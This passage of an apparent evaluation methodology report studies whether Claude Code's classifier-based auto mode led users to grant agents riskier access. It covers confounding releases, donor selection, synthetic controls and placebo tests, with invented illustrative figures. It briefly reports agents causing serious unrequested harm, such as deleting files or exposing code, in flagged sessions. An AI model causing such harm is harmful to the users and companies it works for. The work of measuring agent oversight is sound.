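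Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded some failed permission requests as refusals by the user, for example when a connected program returned an invalid answer. Later versions record these failures under "config", the label for automatic decisions. Anthropic's index of weekly digests (2026) lists version 2.1.216 in the week of 20 July. Suppose that users approve 970 of 1,000 requests, and that 6 of the 30 recorded refusals are really failures. The approval rate would be 97.0% before the update and 97.6% (970 of 994) after it, and recorded refusals would fall by a fifth. This would make users look less careful just before the launch, even if their behavior hadn't changed.

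Other breaks affect different measures:

- From 6 May, the pull-request count includes requests created through connected tools as well as those created by shell commands. The count rises even if output is flat.
- From 17 July, the "/fork" command opens a separate background session instead of a subagent within the current one. The same work therefore produces more parallel sessions.
- From version 2.1.222, released in the week of 3 August, Claude Code names a connected service only on model requests that use that service's results. It used to name the service on every request after the first call, so the documentation warns of a "step down" in charts of this kind. An evaluator could mistake it for people using less of the access they had granted.
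- From 21 August, cost estimates include a 10% premium for customers who require processing in the United States.
- On 26 August, Claude Code widened the set of company-managed sessions that send no analytics. Two days later it partly reversed this, so some companies' sessions may be missing for two days.

A product change can also distort a metric whose definition stays the same. Claude Code logs a "user prompt" whenever a turn begins, including turns that the software starts on its own. After 17 August, sessions that resume without the user may therefore add to the count of user prompts. An analyst who treats prompts per session as a sign of close supervision would then mistake these automatic turns for more supervision.

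The best remedy is to recount from the raw records, using one definition for every week. This works for the pull-request count if the older logs include calls to connected tools. It fails where older versions never recorded the information. In Cowork, for example, only newer versions of the desktop app report the permission mode and the classifier's verdict, according to Anthropic's documentation. The number of recorded auto mode sessions will therefore grow as people update, even if actual use stays the same. The evaluator can restrict the analysis to users who had the newer version throughout, or abandon the measure.

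A dummy variable at the release date accounts poorly for a new version, because users update at different times. If half of them update in the first week and the rest over the following month, a sudden break in the records appears as a gradual rise or fall in the average, which is easy to mistake for a slow change in trust. The model's term for the release should instead depend on the share of sessions running the new version each week.

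### What can still separate two changes

Some customers got a new default model without auto mode, or the reverse. Opus 5 became the default for Max subscribers in July, while Pro subscribers kept Sonnet 5. Both plans got auto mode on 14 August. If riskier delegation rose equally on the two plans, the new model probably explains little of the rise. For seat-based Enterprise customers, Opus 5 became the default model on 28 August, but auto mode did not become the default until 28 September. The month in between can show the effect of the new default model under manual approval. However, these customers could already choose Opus 5 before 28 August, and those keenest on it had probably done so.

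Changes that launch together can affect different people. On 14 August, users of older models got the same new permission default as everyone else but kept the task-tracking tools that users of newer models lost. Records of which model handled each request let us compare the two groups, though people who stay on an old model may be cautious about other things too.

Software versions offer a similar way to separate the changes. Forked subagents became the default in version 2.1.232, according to Anthropic's *Week 33 · August 10–14, 2026* (2026). On most systems, auto mode as the default required only 2.1.228, so users who stopped at versions 2.1.228 to 2.1.231 got it without forked subagents as the default. Windows has no such group because auto mode as the default required 2.1.233 there, and that version already included the forked subagent default and the withdrawal of task-tracking tools.

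The weakness of this comparison is that people or their employers choose when to update. Claude Code checks for updates when it starts, so occasional users tend to fall behind. Companies that approve each version in advance probably also supervise agents more strictly. Comparing late updaters with early ones would mix these differences with the effect of the software. Comparing each person's sessions just before and after their own update is better, but the timing may still not be accidental, for instance if someone updates to start a big project.

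The evaluator can also use measures that only one of the changes could affect. Auto-continue can lengthen unattended work, but it shouldn't change how often users reject a plan or what access they grant at the start of a session. If users grant more access in the first minutes of new sessions, before any limit could have interrupted them, auto-continue is an unlikely cause. The evaluator can also identify the runs that resumed after a limit reset and count their hours separately. Anthropic's *Week 34 · August 17–21, 2026* (2026) explains how to turn the feature off, but the few users who do so are presumably those who mind unattended work the most, which would make them a poor comparison group.

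Reversing a change helps identify its effect if the change lasted long enough for the effect to be measured. Anthropic introduced the limit of 200 subagents per session on 17 July and removed it on 7 August, the same day it announced the new default and stopped charging for the classifier. Even if long sessions shrank when the limit began and recovered when it ended, the recovery could have had other causes. The permission checks of 13 August lasted only a day, so they can't explain a rise that continued into September, but a day is also too short to estimate their effect.

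### Reporting a combined effect or a range

If the evaluator can't separate the effects of the changes, they should report the combined effect and call it the change in write access after the August releases. The combined effect is enough to decide whether production systems need more protection, since the danger is the same whichever change caused it, but it isn't enough to decide whether to bring permission prompts back.

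A range is more informative if there is some outside evidence on the size of the other changes:

launch effect = combined effect − effect of the other changes.

Suppose interviews and earlier releases suggest that the other changes in the invented case moved write access by between −0.2 and +0.6 points. Subtracting that range from the combined effect of 1.025 points gives a launch effect between 0.425 and 1.225. The upper end exceeds the combined effect because some of the other changes may have reduced write access, as withdrawing a tool might if it made the agent less useful. This range does not account for random error. Adding an approximate 95% margin, based on the standard error of 0.35 from the seasonal correction, widens it to between −0.3 and 1.9, which includes zero.

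### Subtracting the effect of a new model

A comparison group can replace part of that guesswork. Suppose that in week 26 the invented company also released a new model to subscribers and API customers, who pay by use. Only subscribers got the new safeguard, and API customers kept manual approval. Over the next 12 weeks, API customers' write access averaged 0.70 points above its projection. Taking off the 0.45 points for September leaves 0.25 for the model, so the estimate for subscribers becomes

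1.025 − 0.25 = 0.775 points,

or about 8 extra sessions with write access per 1,000, compared with roughly 15 before either correction.

If September affects both groups equally, the analyst doesn't need to know how large the effect is. Subtracting the API customers' whole rise from the uncorrected estimate gives 1.475 − 0.70 = 0.775, the same result as before, and any error in the figure of 0.45 cancels out. However, the comparison adds noise. If the API series has the same weekly scatter as the subscriber series and the two are independent, the standard error is 0.38, about half the estimate.

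The subtraction assumes that subscribers and API customers respond alike to the new model. If subscribers respond twice as strongly, the model accounts for 0.5 points and the launch for 0.525. If subscribers don't respond to the model at all, the launch accounts for the full 1.025. The model and auto mode may also strengthen each other's effects. In its August announcement, Anthropic says that auto mode makes models such as Opus 5 more practical to leave running for hours. Because API customers had only the model, any extra delegation that requires both is counted in the 0.775 points attributed to the launch. That figure is the relevant one for a company that will keep the model anyway, but it may not apply to the next model.

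Opus 5 came out three weeks before the switch. If the invented model had also come out three weeks before, and had raised write access by 0.25 points from week 23, the last three weeks of the baseline would already include the increase. The projection would then be about 0.14 points higher on average, so the estimated launch effect would include only 0.11 points of the increase. Subtracting the full 0.25 would remove too much. Fitting the API series over the same weeks avoids this mistake, because its projection rises by the same amount.

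There are good reasons to doubt that real API customers and subscribers respond alike. API customers pay for every token, so they may respond less to a more capable model at the same price than subscribers with unused capacity do. The suggestion to try auto mode that appeared in prompts on 26 August could also have led some API customers to switch from manual approval. Because API customers have no claude.ai usage limits, subtracting their rise doesn't remove the effects of auto-continue or the September cut.

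## Choosing comparison products and user groups

The hypothetical estimate of 0.775 points depends on a single comparison group, the API customers. A synthetic control can combine several untreated series, called donors, so that a flaw in one matters less. Together, the donors form the donor pool. Choosing donors matters more than weighting them, because no weights can correct the estimate if every group in the pool reacted to the launch.

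### What makes a useful donor

A useful donor meets four conditions:

- The launch did not affect its users.
- It feels the same outside shocks as the treated group, such as holidays and new models.
- Its measure has the same definition.
- It has a long, stable record from before the launch.

A comparison product's users can take risks at a different rate from subscribers. If subscribers grant write access in 12% of sessions before the launch and the comparison product's users do so in 7%, comparing the changes in the two rates removes the 5-point gap, as long as the gap would have stayed the same without the launch.

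The first two conditions are hard to meet together. A developer at a large company gets the same models as a Pro subscriber and reads the same technology news, so her behavior is a good guide to what subscribers would have done without the launch. But she is also likely to hear about the launch and react to it. Users of an unrelated product would be unaffected by the launch, but they would also miss most of the shocks that the donor is meant to capture.

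Claude Code and Kiro users both approve about 97% of permission prompts, but the two rates may not measure the same thing because each product has its own rules for which actions need a prompt. If Kiro stopped prompting for one harmless command, its approval rate would fall slightly even if its users behaved the same way.

The length of the record matters. For example, the healthcare company Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 employees in February 2026, according to Vorwerck. By August it had about half a year of data, much of it from people still learning the tool.

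### The candidates in August 2026

The second column counts full weeks from 14 August until the group's own default changed or its product gained a similar safeguard.

| Candidate | Full weeks | What makes it comparable | What breaks the comparison | Who could obtain the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise customers | 6 | Same software; auto mode optional | Early switches by administrators; new default model on 28 August | Anthropic, or each company for its own staff |
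| Claude API customers | 6 | Same software; auto mode optional | They pay for every token | Anthropic, or each customer |
| Cloud-platform customers | 6 | Same software; auto mode optional | Auto mode became easier to turn on in July | Mainly the customers themselves |
| Subscribers who had pinned manual approval | No fixed end | Same plans, prices and limits | They chose the setting | Anthropic |
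| Team organisations with manual approval set by an administrator | No fixed end | Same plan; staff did not choose the setting | Their employers are probably stricter | Anthropic, or each employer |
| Organisations with the HIPAA configuration | No fixed end | Same software | Health data calls for unusual care | Anthropic, or each organisation |
| Most other Claude apps | About 10 | Same company and many of the same users | Different work and different measures | Anthropic |
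| Kiro | 12 | Coding agent with similar prompts | Different users and definitions | Amazon |
| Codex | None | Coding agent with similar users | It already had a similar safeguard | OpenAI |

Until late September, Enterprise and API customers could use auto mode but did not get it by default, so their situation was close to the counterfactual in which the default never changed for subscribers. Some of their users had probably turned it on long before August, because Anthropic had planned to give both groups access within days of the March preview. They can still serve as donors, since some subscribers would also have kept turning it on without the default change.

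Anthropic made the classifier free only for subscribers, so comparing them with Enterprise and API customers measures the combined effect of the new default and the free classifier.

Leaving out the transition window of 7 to 27 August also removes two of the six weeks. The remaining four start on 28 August, the day Opus 5 became the default model for seat-based Enterprise customers. Their data therefore include no post-launch period that falls after the transition but before the model change, so API customers are the better choice.

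An organisation on the old default may still have its own automatic reviewer. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Nuro had started building one before auto mode came out. It passed each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. An evaluator should ask large customers about such tools before treating those customers as examples of manual approval.

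Cloud-platform customers have a less stable baseline. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry required a special setting until a software version released in July removed that requirement. If this change was still increasing auto mode use on those platforms in August, use among these donors would rise for a reason that did not apply to subscribers, and the estimated launch effect would be too small.

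A company with some staff on the Team plan and others on Amazon Bedrock could compare the two groups itself. According to Anthropic's changelog, the usage data customers can export began to include the plan, seat type and provider on 3 November, so for August the company would have to work out who was in each group from its own account records.

Team organisations whose administrators had already set manual approval are probably the best donors, if there are enough of them. They have the same plan, usage limits and free classifier as the treated Team customers, their default did not change in September, and their employees did not choose the setting. These organisations may be stricter than most, so the evaluator should check that the two groups followed similar trends before August.

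Organisations with the HIPAA configuration also kept manual approval after September, so they are useful for a longer follow-up. However, according to Anthropic's documentation, their terminal sessions now display a message that auto mode isn't the default, along with the keys that turn it on. This encourages users to switch, but the comparison relies on their behaviour staying unaffected.

The other Claude apps kept their old defaults until late October, but their users do different work. Someone who asks Cowork to tidy a folder of invoices has no production database to expose, so the write-access measure may have no counterpart in Cowork. Many users of these apps also use Claude Code and may carry over habits from it.

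Kiro had no AI reviewer until 10 November, which leaves the full 12 weeks clear. Giri and Raina say Amazon staff had been using the feature for two weeks by then, so Amazon should leave its own employees out of the series. Codex is much less suitable because it already had a mode called Auto-review, and OpenAI released a new version of it about a week before Anthropic's announcement, at the end of the baseline.

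Neither competitor has much reason to share its session records, but each might agree to run the same scoring program on its own data and publish only a weekly index, which would show the trend but not the number of users.

### Contamination and its direction

Contamination is a change in a donor caused by the safeguard launch itself. The analyst subtracts the donors' change from the subscribers' change, so

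estimated effect = true effect on subscribers − effect of the launch on the donors.

The size of the error depends on the weight given to the affected donors, and its direction only on whether the launch raised or lowered their outcomes. The next table covers the case where the launch made subscribers grant more access.

| What the launch leads people to do | Donor's write access | Estimated offset |
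|---|---|---|
| Enterprise administrators turn auto mode on early | Up | Too low |
| Employees bring relaxed habits from a personal account to a work account | Up | Too low |
| A competitor adds a similar safeguard and its users relax | Up | Too low |
| People still on manual approval read about the launch and trust agents more | Up | Too low |
| People still on manual approval read about the launch and check prompts more carefully | Down | Too high |
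| Users with risky work leave a competing agent for Claude Code | Down | Too high |

Most of these shift the donors in the same direction as the subscribers, which hides any offset. Finding no effect is therefore weak evidence that there was no offset if the donors had heard the news or could get auto mode themselves.

Coverage of the launch could make donor users more or less careful. After reading about the tester study, one developer may conclude that auto mode makes agents safe, while another, whose employer still uses manual approval, may start reading the prompts properly. Interviews with donor users could show which reaction was more common.

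Early switching by Enterprise administrators is easier to trace because it requires changing a company-wide setting. The evaluator can safely drop organisations that had made auto mode their default before 7 August. Dropping those that switched afterwards is riskier, because the remaining organisations would be those that heard the news and still declined. Keeping the later switchers in the main analysis is better, although it makes the estimate too low, and the evaluator can report the result without them as a check.

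Users who switch products can create an apparent effect even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose Claude Code and a competing agent each have 1,000 users, 140 of whom work on production systems. Then 25 of the competitor's production users move to Claude Code because of auto mode. The share of production users on Claude Code rises from 14% to 16.1% (165 of 1,025), and the competitor's falls to 11.8% (115 of 975). The products now differ by 4.3 points, although the same 280 people are doing the same work as before.

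Tracking only existing Claude Code accounts removes the newcomers, but the competitor's series still falls by 2.2 points because the people who left no longer have sessions there.

People with two accounts can create the same illusion by moving jobs between them. A developer who has a manual Enterprise account at work and auto mode on her own Pro plan might run a risky migration on the Pro plan to avoid the prompts. Measured risk then rises among subscribers and falls in the Enterprise donor group. If she prefers prompts for risky work, she'll run it on the Enterprise account instead, which will make offset among subscribers harder to see.

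The treated group can also contain untreated sessions. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists a bug, fixed in version 2.1.251, that started the first session on a new installation in manual mode even when the account's default was auto mode. Counting these sessions as treated slightly dilutes the measured effect. They would also make a poor control group, because people trying out a new installation are not doing typical work.

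### Why people who chose a setting make poor donors

Subscribers who had pinned manual approval may be a poor control group, even though they use the same product on the same plans and the launch did not change their default. They are probably more cautious than other subscribers, and cautious people may also respond less to other changes. If a new model raises write access by 0.25 points among ordinary subscribers and by 0.05 among those who pinned manual approval, subtracting the second figure leaves 0.20 points of the model's effect in the launch estimate.

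The timing of the choice can also bias the comparison, because people often change a setting after something goes wrong. A developer who pins manual approval the day after an agent deletes her files will probably grant very little access that week and then gradually grant more. If a comparison group has many such people, the access it grants will rise even without the launch, and the analyst would subtract that recovery from the launch effect. The analyst can reduce this problem by including only people who had the setting in place for several months before August.

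The launch then changed who was in the group, because some of these users were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Counting only those who declined would leave the most cautious members of an already cautious group. Counting everyone who had the setting on 6 August keeps the group intact but includes some users who will be using auto mode.

Self-selection also weakens Anthropic's two published comparisons of manual and auto mode.

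Among sessions flagged by the safety systems, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3% in manual sessions and 2.4% in auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant a score of 7 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, where a 10 would be something like leaking a company's entire source code. The gap appeared at every severity level that Anthropic tested, so it does not depend on the cutoff.

It's unclear how much of the difference auto mode caused, because the flagging rates are unknown and people choose modes according to the work. The Gusto engineer switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure, and Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Nuro does so when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. If others do the same, manual sessions contain more of the work that could cause serious harm.

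Suppose, as an invented example, that the mode makes no difference, and that serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that involve production systems and 1% of the others. Sorting alone would produce the published harm rates of 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode if production work made up 59% of the flagged manual sessions and 16% of the flagged auto mode sessions. That split is very uneven, so sorting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could explain a good part of it.

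The comparison is even less informative about offset because it has no earlier period, so it cannot show whether people took more risk after turning auto mode on. It also counts only harm that the user had not explicitly requested, so it leaves out cases of offset where someone trusts the classifier enough to order a dangerous deletion and then regrets it.

The other comparison is the 25% higher pull request count among Team and Enterprise adopters of auto mode. Auto mode probably caused some of this difference, because it makes new kinds of work possible. For example, the Nuro engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by morning.

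Measuring how much developers' output rose after they adopted auto mode requires knowing what they produced before. Suppose other developers ship 100 pull requests and adopters ship 125, but adopters were already shipping 120 before they switched. Their output rose by only about 4%. Even a true 25% increase would not show whether the extra work was riskier or less closely supervised.

A better comparison would be between people who adopted auto mode at different times. People who turned it on in June can serve as a comparison group in May for those who turned it on in April, because both groups eventually made the same choice. Another option is to study companies that switched all their staff at once. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so its data would include people who would never have chosen it themselves, though the company still chose when to switch.

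### When an operating system changes for some users only

A change to an operating system can affect donors and subscribers unequally, even if every group uses the same agent. Apple is testing a change that is directly relevant to how much access people grant. On a Mac, Full Disk Access lets an app read almost everything, including emails, messages and browsing history. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that a test version of macOS 27.3 gives users narrower options, partly because of the risks from more autonomous agents.

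The new design makes granting broad access much more work. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes a default button that lets the user choose particular folders. To grant full access, the user must confirm each type of data separately and then enter a password. The change was still in testing in early December, when a further test version let apps request specific sensitive folders, according to *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026).

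The 12 weeks after the Claude Code launch end on 5 November, before this version appeared. A six-month follow-up could run into the public release, and the share of Mac users in each group would then matter. As an invented example, suppose the new dialog lowers the share of sessions with broad file access by 2 points among Mac users. If 60% of subscribers' sessions run on Macs but only 30% of the donor's do, the subscribers' average falls by 1.2 points and the donor's by 0.6. Subscribers would then appear to have become 0.6 points more careful relative to the donor, which could hide offset of the same size.

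Comparing Mac users with Mac users removes most of this error. The evaluator could also leave out Mac users, but the result would then apply only to people on Windows and Linux.

Windows and Linux users of the same agent can show what would have happened to file access without Apple's new dialog. Known backup apps on the Mac offer a second comparison because, Pogorelec reports, they keep the old behaviour for now. If grants to agents fall while grants to backup apps hold steady, the dialog is a likely cause.

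Any such study would have to account for permissions that users had already granted, which remain valid. A command-line agent usually inherits the access of the terminal app it runs in, so a user who gave that app full access years ago may never see the new dialog. Apple's plans were also public by early October, as Pogorelec reported in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026). Developers had several weeks to ask users for full access under the old rules, so a baseline for Apple's change should end before the plans became public.

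## Building and testing a synthetic control

Once an evaluator has a pool of suitable donors, the synthetic control method uses pre-launch data to calculate each donor's weight. A plain average would give a poor match as much influence as a good one, and an analyst who set the weights by hand could steer the result.

### Calculating the weights

The standard synthetic control method comes from Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*. They studied Proposition 99, a California law that raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from January 1989 and funded anti-smoking campaigns. The rest of the country was a poor comparison because smoking had been falling faster in California for years, so they built a "synthetic California" from several other states.

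With *J* donors, the counterfactual in week *t* is

counterfactual(*t*) = *w*₁·*Y*₁(*t*) + *w*₂·*Y*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ⱼ·*Y*ⱼ(*t*),

where each *Y* is one donor's measure and each *w* is its weight. No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to one. In the simplest version, the software tries to make the weighted average follow the treated series before the launch, by minimising the sum of the squared weekly gaps between them. The weights then stay fixed, and the gap in each week after the launch is the estimated effect.

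These limits on the weights prevent extrapolation by keeping the synthetic series between the lowest and highest donors. But a group outside that range has no good match. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales of any state in the data in every year before 1989. When Abadie and colleagues tried to build a synthetic New Hampshire, the average squared error was 3,437, compared with about 3 for California. They recommend against using the method when the fit is poor.

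The California study used 38 donor states and 19 years of data from before the law. Only five states received weight: Utah (0.334), Nevada (0.234), Montana (0.199), Colorado (0.164) and Connecticut (0.069). In 1988, cigarette sales were about 90 packs per person in California and 92 in synthetic California, while the average for all 38 donors was 114. From 1989 to 2000, annual sales in California were almost 20 packs per person lower than in synthetic California, a reduction of about 25%.

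The weights can also account for characteristics other than the outcome. Abadie and colleagues matched states on cigarette prices, income, beer consumption and the share of people aged 15 to 24. For a coding agent, useful characteristics might include the shares of sessions that come from new users, take place at weekends or use the newest model. *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) advises including such variables because matching a known difference directly is easier than relying on the outcome series to reveal it.

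Calculating the weights requires no data from after the launch, so an evaluator can publish them before anyone knows the result. Abadie (2021) compares this to registering the analysis plan of a clinical trial. Anthropic announced the new Claude Code default a week before the switch, which would have been enough time to set the weights using data up to 6 August.

### The invented series with three donors

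The next table adds three invented donors to the series on production access. The figures are averages for the 26 weeks before the launch and the 12 weeks after it.

| Group | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise customers | 0.5 | 10.4% | 13.0% |
| Cloud-platform customers | 0.3 | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Another agent product | 0.2 | 11.5% | 14.25% |
| Synthetic control | 1.0 | 11.25% | 13.85% |
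| Subscribers, who got the safeguard | None | 11.25% | 14.625% |

The synthetic value after the launch is

0.5 × 13.0 + 0.3 × 15.0 + 0.2 × 14.25 = 13.85%,

so the estimated effect is 14.625 − 13.85 = 0.775 points. Segmented regression gave 1.475 points for the same subscribers. Their old trend accounts for a rise of 1.90 points between the two periods, but the synthetic control rose by 2.60. The extra 0.70 points came from something that also affected groups without the safeguard, such as a new model or the return to work in September. The result equals the earlier estimate from API customers only because the numbers were chosen that way. Two real comparisons would seldom agree so neatly.

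Matching only the two averages before the launch is a simplification, because many sets of weights produce the same average. Weights of about 0.23 on Enterprise and 0.77 on the other agent also give 11.25%, but lead to an estimate of 0.66 points. Weights of about 0.60 on Enterprise and 0.40 on the cloud platforms lead to an estimate of 0.82 points. The full method chooses between such sets by comparing the series week by week.

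A donor can also match the subscribers' average while following a different trend. Suppose one donor stayed at 11.25% throughout. It would match the subscribers' average but be 1.25 points too high in week 0 and 1.25 points too low in week 25. An analyst who gave it all the weight would estimate an effect of 3.375 points, the same as a plain before-and-after comparison.

An evaluator should fit and plot every week, not just match an average over the whole period, because groups of agent users have a short history and may be growing in different ways. Matching averages is sometimes enough. Abadie describes a study of German reunification that matched West Germany's average GDP per person for 1981–90, along with other economic characteristics. The resulting combination of Austria, the United States, Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands tracked West Germany closely as far back as 1960, because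 the economies of rich countries tend to move together.

### Why a close fit over a few weeks may be chance

The case for the method rests on a model of what moves each group's outcome. In simplified form,

outcome = common trend + shock × sensitivity + noise.

A shock is an event such as the return to work in September, and sensitivity is how strongly a group responds to it. A group that uses the agent mostly at the office will respond more than a group of hobbyists. Nobody can observe these sensitivities directly, and several kinds of shock may occur at once.

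A synthetic control with the same sensitivities as the treated group will stay close to it through repeated shocks, while one with different sensitivities will stay close only if random noise happens to cancel the difference. Suppose noise alone would bring the two series within half a point of each other in half of all weeks, independently from week to week. They would then stay that close for 4 weeks in a row one time in 16, but for 26 weeks in a row only about one time in 67 million. The real odds of a chance match are higher because the software searches for the weights that give the closest fit, and every extra donor gives it more combinations to try.

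Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida show the problem in simulated data where only one donor responds to the same shocks as the treated group. Ideally, that donor would get a weight of 1.

| Periods before treatment | Donors | Fit before treatment | Weight on the right donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | Good but not perfect | Close to 1 |
| 4 | 19 | Perfect | 0.79 |
| 20 | 199 | Closer than with 19 donors | 0.53 |
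| 4 | 199 | Perfect | 0 |

Each row is a single simulated data set. In the first row, the errors after treatment were about as large as those before it. In the other three they were much larger, even though the fit before treatment looked better. An analyst with real data sees only the fit before treatment, and so could easily prefer the worst of the four designs.

If all four invented series have independent weekly scatter of 0.44 points, even a synthetic control with exactly the right sensitivities will miss the subscribers' value by about 0.52 points in a typical week. Some of that miss comes from scatter in the donors, though averaging them reduces it. If adding fifty more donors cut the typical miss to 0.1 points, the weights would be fitting noise.

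Only about 19 full weeks separate the March preview from the August announcement, so an evaluator of Claude Code should use a few carefully chosen donors instead of every user group with available data.

### When the launch changes the donors

The weights also show how contamination affects the result. If the launch changes donor *j*'s outcome by *c*ⱼ points, the synthetic series is wrong by

*w*₁·*c*₁ + *w*₂·*c*₂ + … + *w*ⱼ·*c*ⱼ,

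and the estimated effect is wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose some Enterprise administrators turned auto mode on early because of the launch, and this raised production access among Enterprise customers by 0.4 points. Enterprise has a weight of 0.5 in the synthetic series, so the series is 0.20 points too high. Without this contamination, it would have been 13.65%, and the gap would have been 0.975 points instead of 0.775.

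The 0.4 points could be based partly on Anthropic's records of how many Enterprise sessions moved to auto mode early. If the launch caused 20% of Enterprise sessions to switch early, and access in those sessions rose by 2 points as a result, the average for all Enterprise sessions would rise by 0.4 points.

Contamination in another donor can partly cancel the error. If the other agent product lost users with production systems to Claude Code, lowering its own share by 0.5 points, the synthetic series would be 0.10 points lower. The two errors together would leave the series 0.10 points too high, and the corrected gap would be 0.875.

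An evaluator can also calculate how much contamination would overturn the finding. If no other donor was affected, the launch would have had to *reduce* production access among Enterprise customers by 1.55 points for contamination to account for the entire 0.775 points. News of the launch could have made these customers much more careful, but that would be a large response from people whose own default had not changed.

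The California study suggests that the choice of donors can change the estimate considerably. Abadie and colleagues excluded states that had introduced large tobacco-control programmes or raised cigarette taxes sharply. They estimated that by 1997 the law had reduced annual cigarette sales by 24 packs per person. An earlier study, which compared California with the rest of the country, had estimated a reduction of about 14 packs. Abadie and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the earlier study's inclusion of states with similar laws.

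But excluding a contaminated donor can make the match worse. Without Enterprise customers, both remaining donors in the invented example start above the subscribers' 11.25%, so no permitted weights can match it. The closest match puts all the weight on the other agent product, which was 0.25 points higher than the subscribers before the launch. The gap after the launch is 0.375 points, or 0.625 after adjusting for the earlier difference. Keeping Enterprise customers and correcting for an estimated 0.4 points of contamination may be better than removing them, provided the evaluator reports both results.

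### Placebo tests across donors

A standard error based on weekly noise leaves out the main uncertainty, which is whether the donors would have kept moving like the treated group. With the invented weights fixed and the same independent scatter, the difference between the two groups' changes would have a standard error of only about 0.18 points, but that figure assumes the weights are right.

Abadie and colleagues use placebo tests to judge whether the gap could be due to chance. The analyst pretends that one of the donors got the safeguard, builds a synthetic version of that donor and calculates its gap after the launch date. After repeating this for every donor, the analyst checks whether the real gap is unusually large compared with the placebo gaps. If groups that got no safeguard often show gaps just as large, the real one is weak evidence of an effect.

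The next table does this for the invented donors. It leaves subscribers out of the placebo comparisons so that the launch effect can't influence those comparisons.

| Group treated as if it got the safeguard | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers (the real case) | 0 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Another agent product | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Enterprise customers | −1.10 | −1.25 | −0.15 |
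| Cloud-platform customers | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The subscribers' change is about three times the size of the next largest. But subscribers would have the largest change one time in four by chance if all four groups were equally likely to. The *p*-value is the share of all *J* + 1 groups, including the treated one, with a result at least as extreme as the treated group's. With three donors, it can't be lower than 0.25, even if the launch had raised production access by 20 points. A *p*-value of 0.05, the usual threshold, requires at least 19 donors, and 0.01 requires at least 99.

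The table also shows why some placebos are hard to interpret. Enterprise customers have the lowest share and cloud-platform customers the highest, so neither has a close match, and their gaps existed long before the launch. Abadie and colleagues dealt with this by dividing each state's average squared gap after the law by its average squared gap before it. California's ratio was about 130, higher than that of any of the 38 donors, which gives a *p*-value of 1/39, or 0.026. When they kept only the 19 donors that fitted almost as well as California, California again had the largest effect, with a *p*-value of 1/20.

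Two methods get more comparisons from a small pool. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) combines placebo donors with placebo dates, which are false launch dates before the real one. In *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, Lei and Sudijono (2024) leave out two groups at a time instead of one, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of groups. In their simulations with 30 groups, this produced fewer false positives than the maximum their theory allows. For California, it gave a *p*-value of 0.024, close to the standard result.

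The second approach would not solve the problem in the invented example. With four groups and a 0.05 threshold, the general guarantee for the leave-two-out test is only a false positive rate of at most 25%. The actual rate may be lower, but it is hard to tell from four groups.

Placebo tests also assume that every group was equally likely to be treated. Lei and Sudijono found that California's result would stay significant if each state's probability of adopting the law were between about 0.7 and 1.4 times what it would be if all states were equally likely to adopt it. Anthropic did not randomly choose which customers got auto mode first. If it picked subscribers because they were already becoming more comfortable with unattended agents, their gap could be the largest even if the launch had no effect. The *p*-value therefore helps judge whether the gap is unusual, but it is not the exact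 probability of a false alarm.

Conventional confidence intervals can also be too narrow. Spruk (2026), in *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit*, simulated short records and found that 95% intervals contained the true effect only 82% of the time. The usual calculation measures the noise in the same weeks it uses to fit the weights, so it understates the errors.

Spruk's alternative fits the weights to the early pre-launch weeks, then uses the later pre-launch weeks to measure how far the synthetic series drifts from the actual one. The interval allows that drift to continue and to bend by a limited amount, and the evaluator can report how much bending would make the interval include zero. For German reunification, that amount is more than any of the untreated countries showed. For California, it is less than most of the untreated states showed, so the method's best-known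 result is less secure than its *p*-value of 0.026 suggests.

### Why twenty segments are not twenty donors

An evaluator with three donor products could divide one of them into segments, for example by country, industry or company size, to reach the 19 donor series needed for a *p*-value of 0.05, but the segments would not be independent. All Enterprise segments have the same administrators' controls and sales terms, and the August switch to Opus 5 reached seat-based customers in every country and industry at once.

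Shared events make the placebo gaps too small. Suppose that over 12 weeks, random events typically move a whole product's average by 0.4 points, and events within one segment move that segment by another 0.1. The evaluator compares each Enterprise segment with the other 18. Enterprise-wide events affect all of them, so those effects cancel out and a typical placebo gap is only about 0.1 points.

Subscribers belong to a different product group that has its own events. Even if the launch had no effect, the typical gap between subscribers and the Enterprise segments would be about 0.57 points. In roughly 70% of such studies, subscribers would have the largest gap and the evaluator would report a *p*-value of 0.05, compared with 5% of studies under a valid test.

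Segments can still improve the match. If subscribers include many small software firms, the small firms among Enterprise customers may be a better donor than all Enterprise customers together. But the evaluator should not count each segment as separate evidence when calculating the *p*-value. That calculation should be based on the number of groups with largely separate shocks, and Claude Code may have fewer than ten.

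### Alternatives to the standard method

Several methods relax the limits on the weights or add information that the standard version ignores.

| Method | What it adds | When it helps | Main risk with a short record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic control with a constant gap | A fixed difference between the treated group and its match | The treated group is consistently higher or lower than every donor | The extra freedom makes a chance fit easier |
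| Augmented synthetic control | A model that corrects the remaining mismatch | The donors come close but can't match the treated group | The correction extrapolates from very few donors |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | Weights for weeks as well as donors | Some earlier weeks predict the period after the launch better than others | A few unusual weeks can determine the result |
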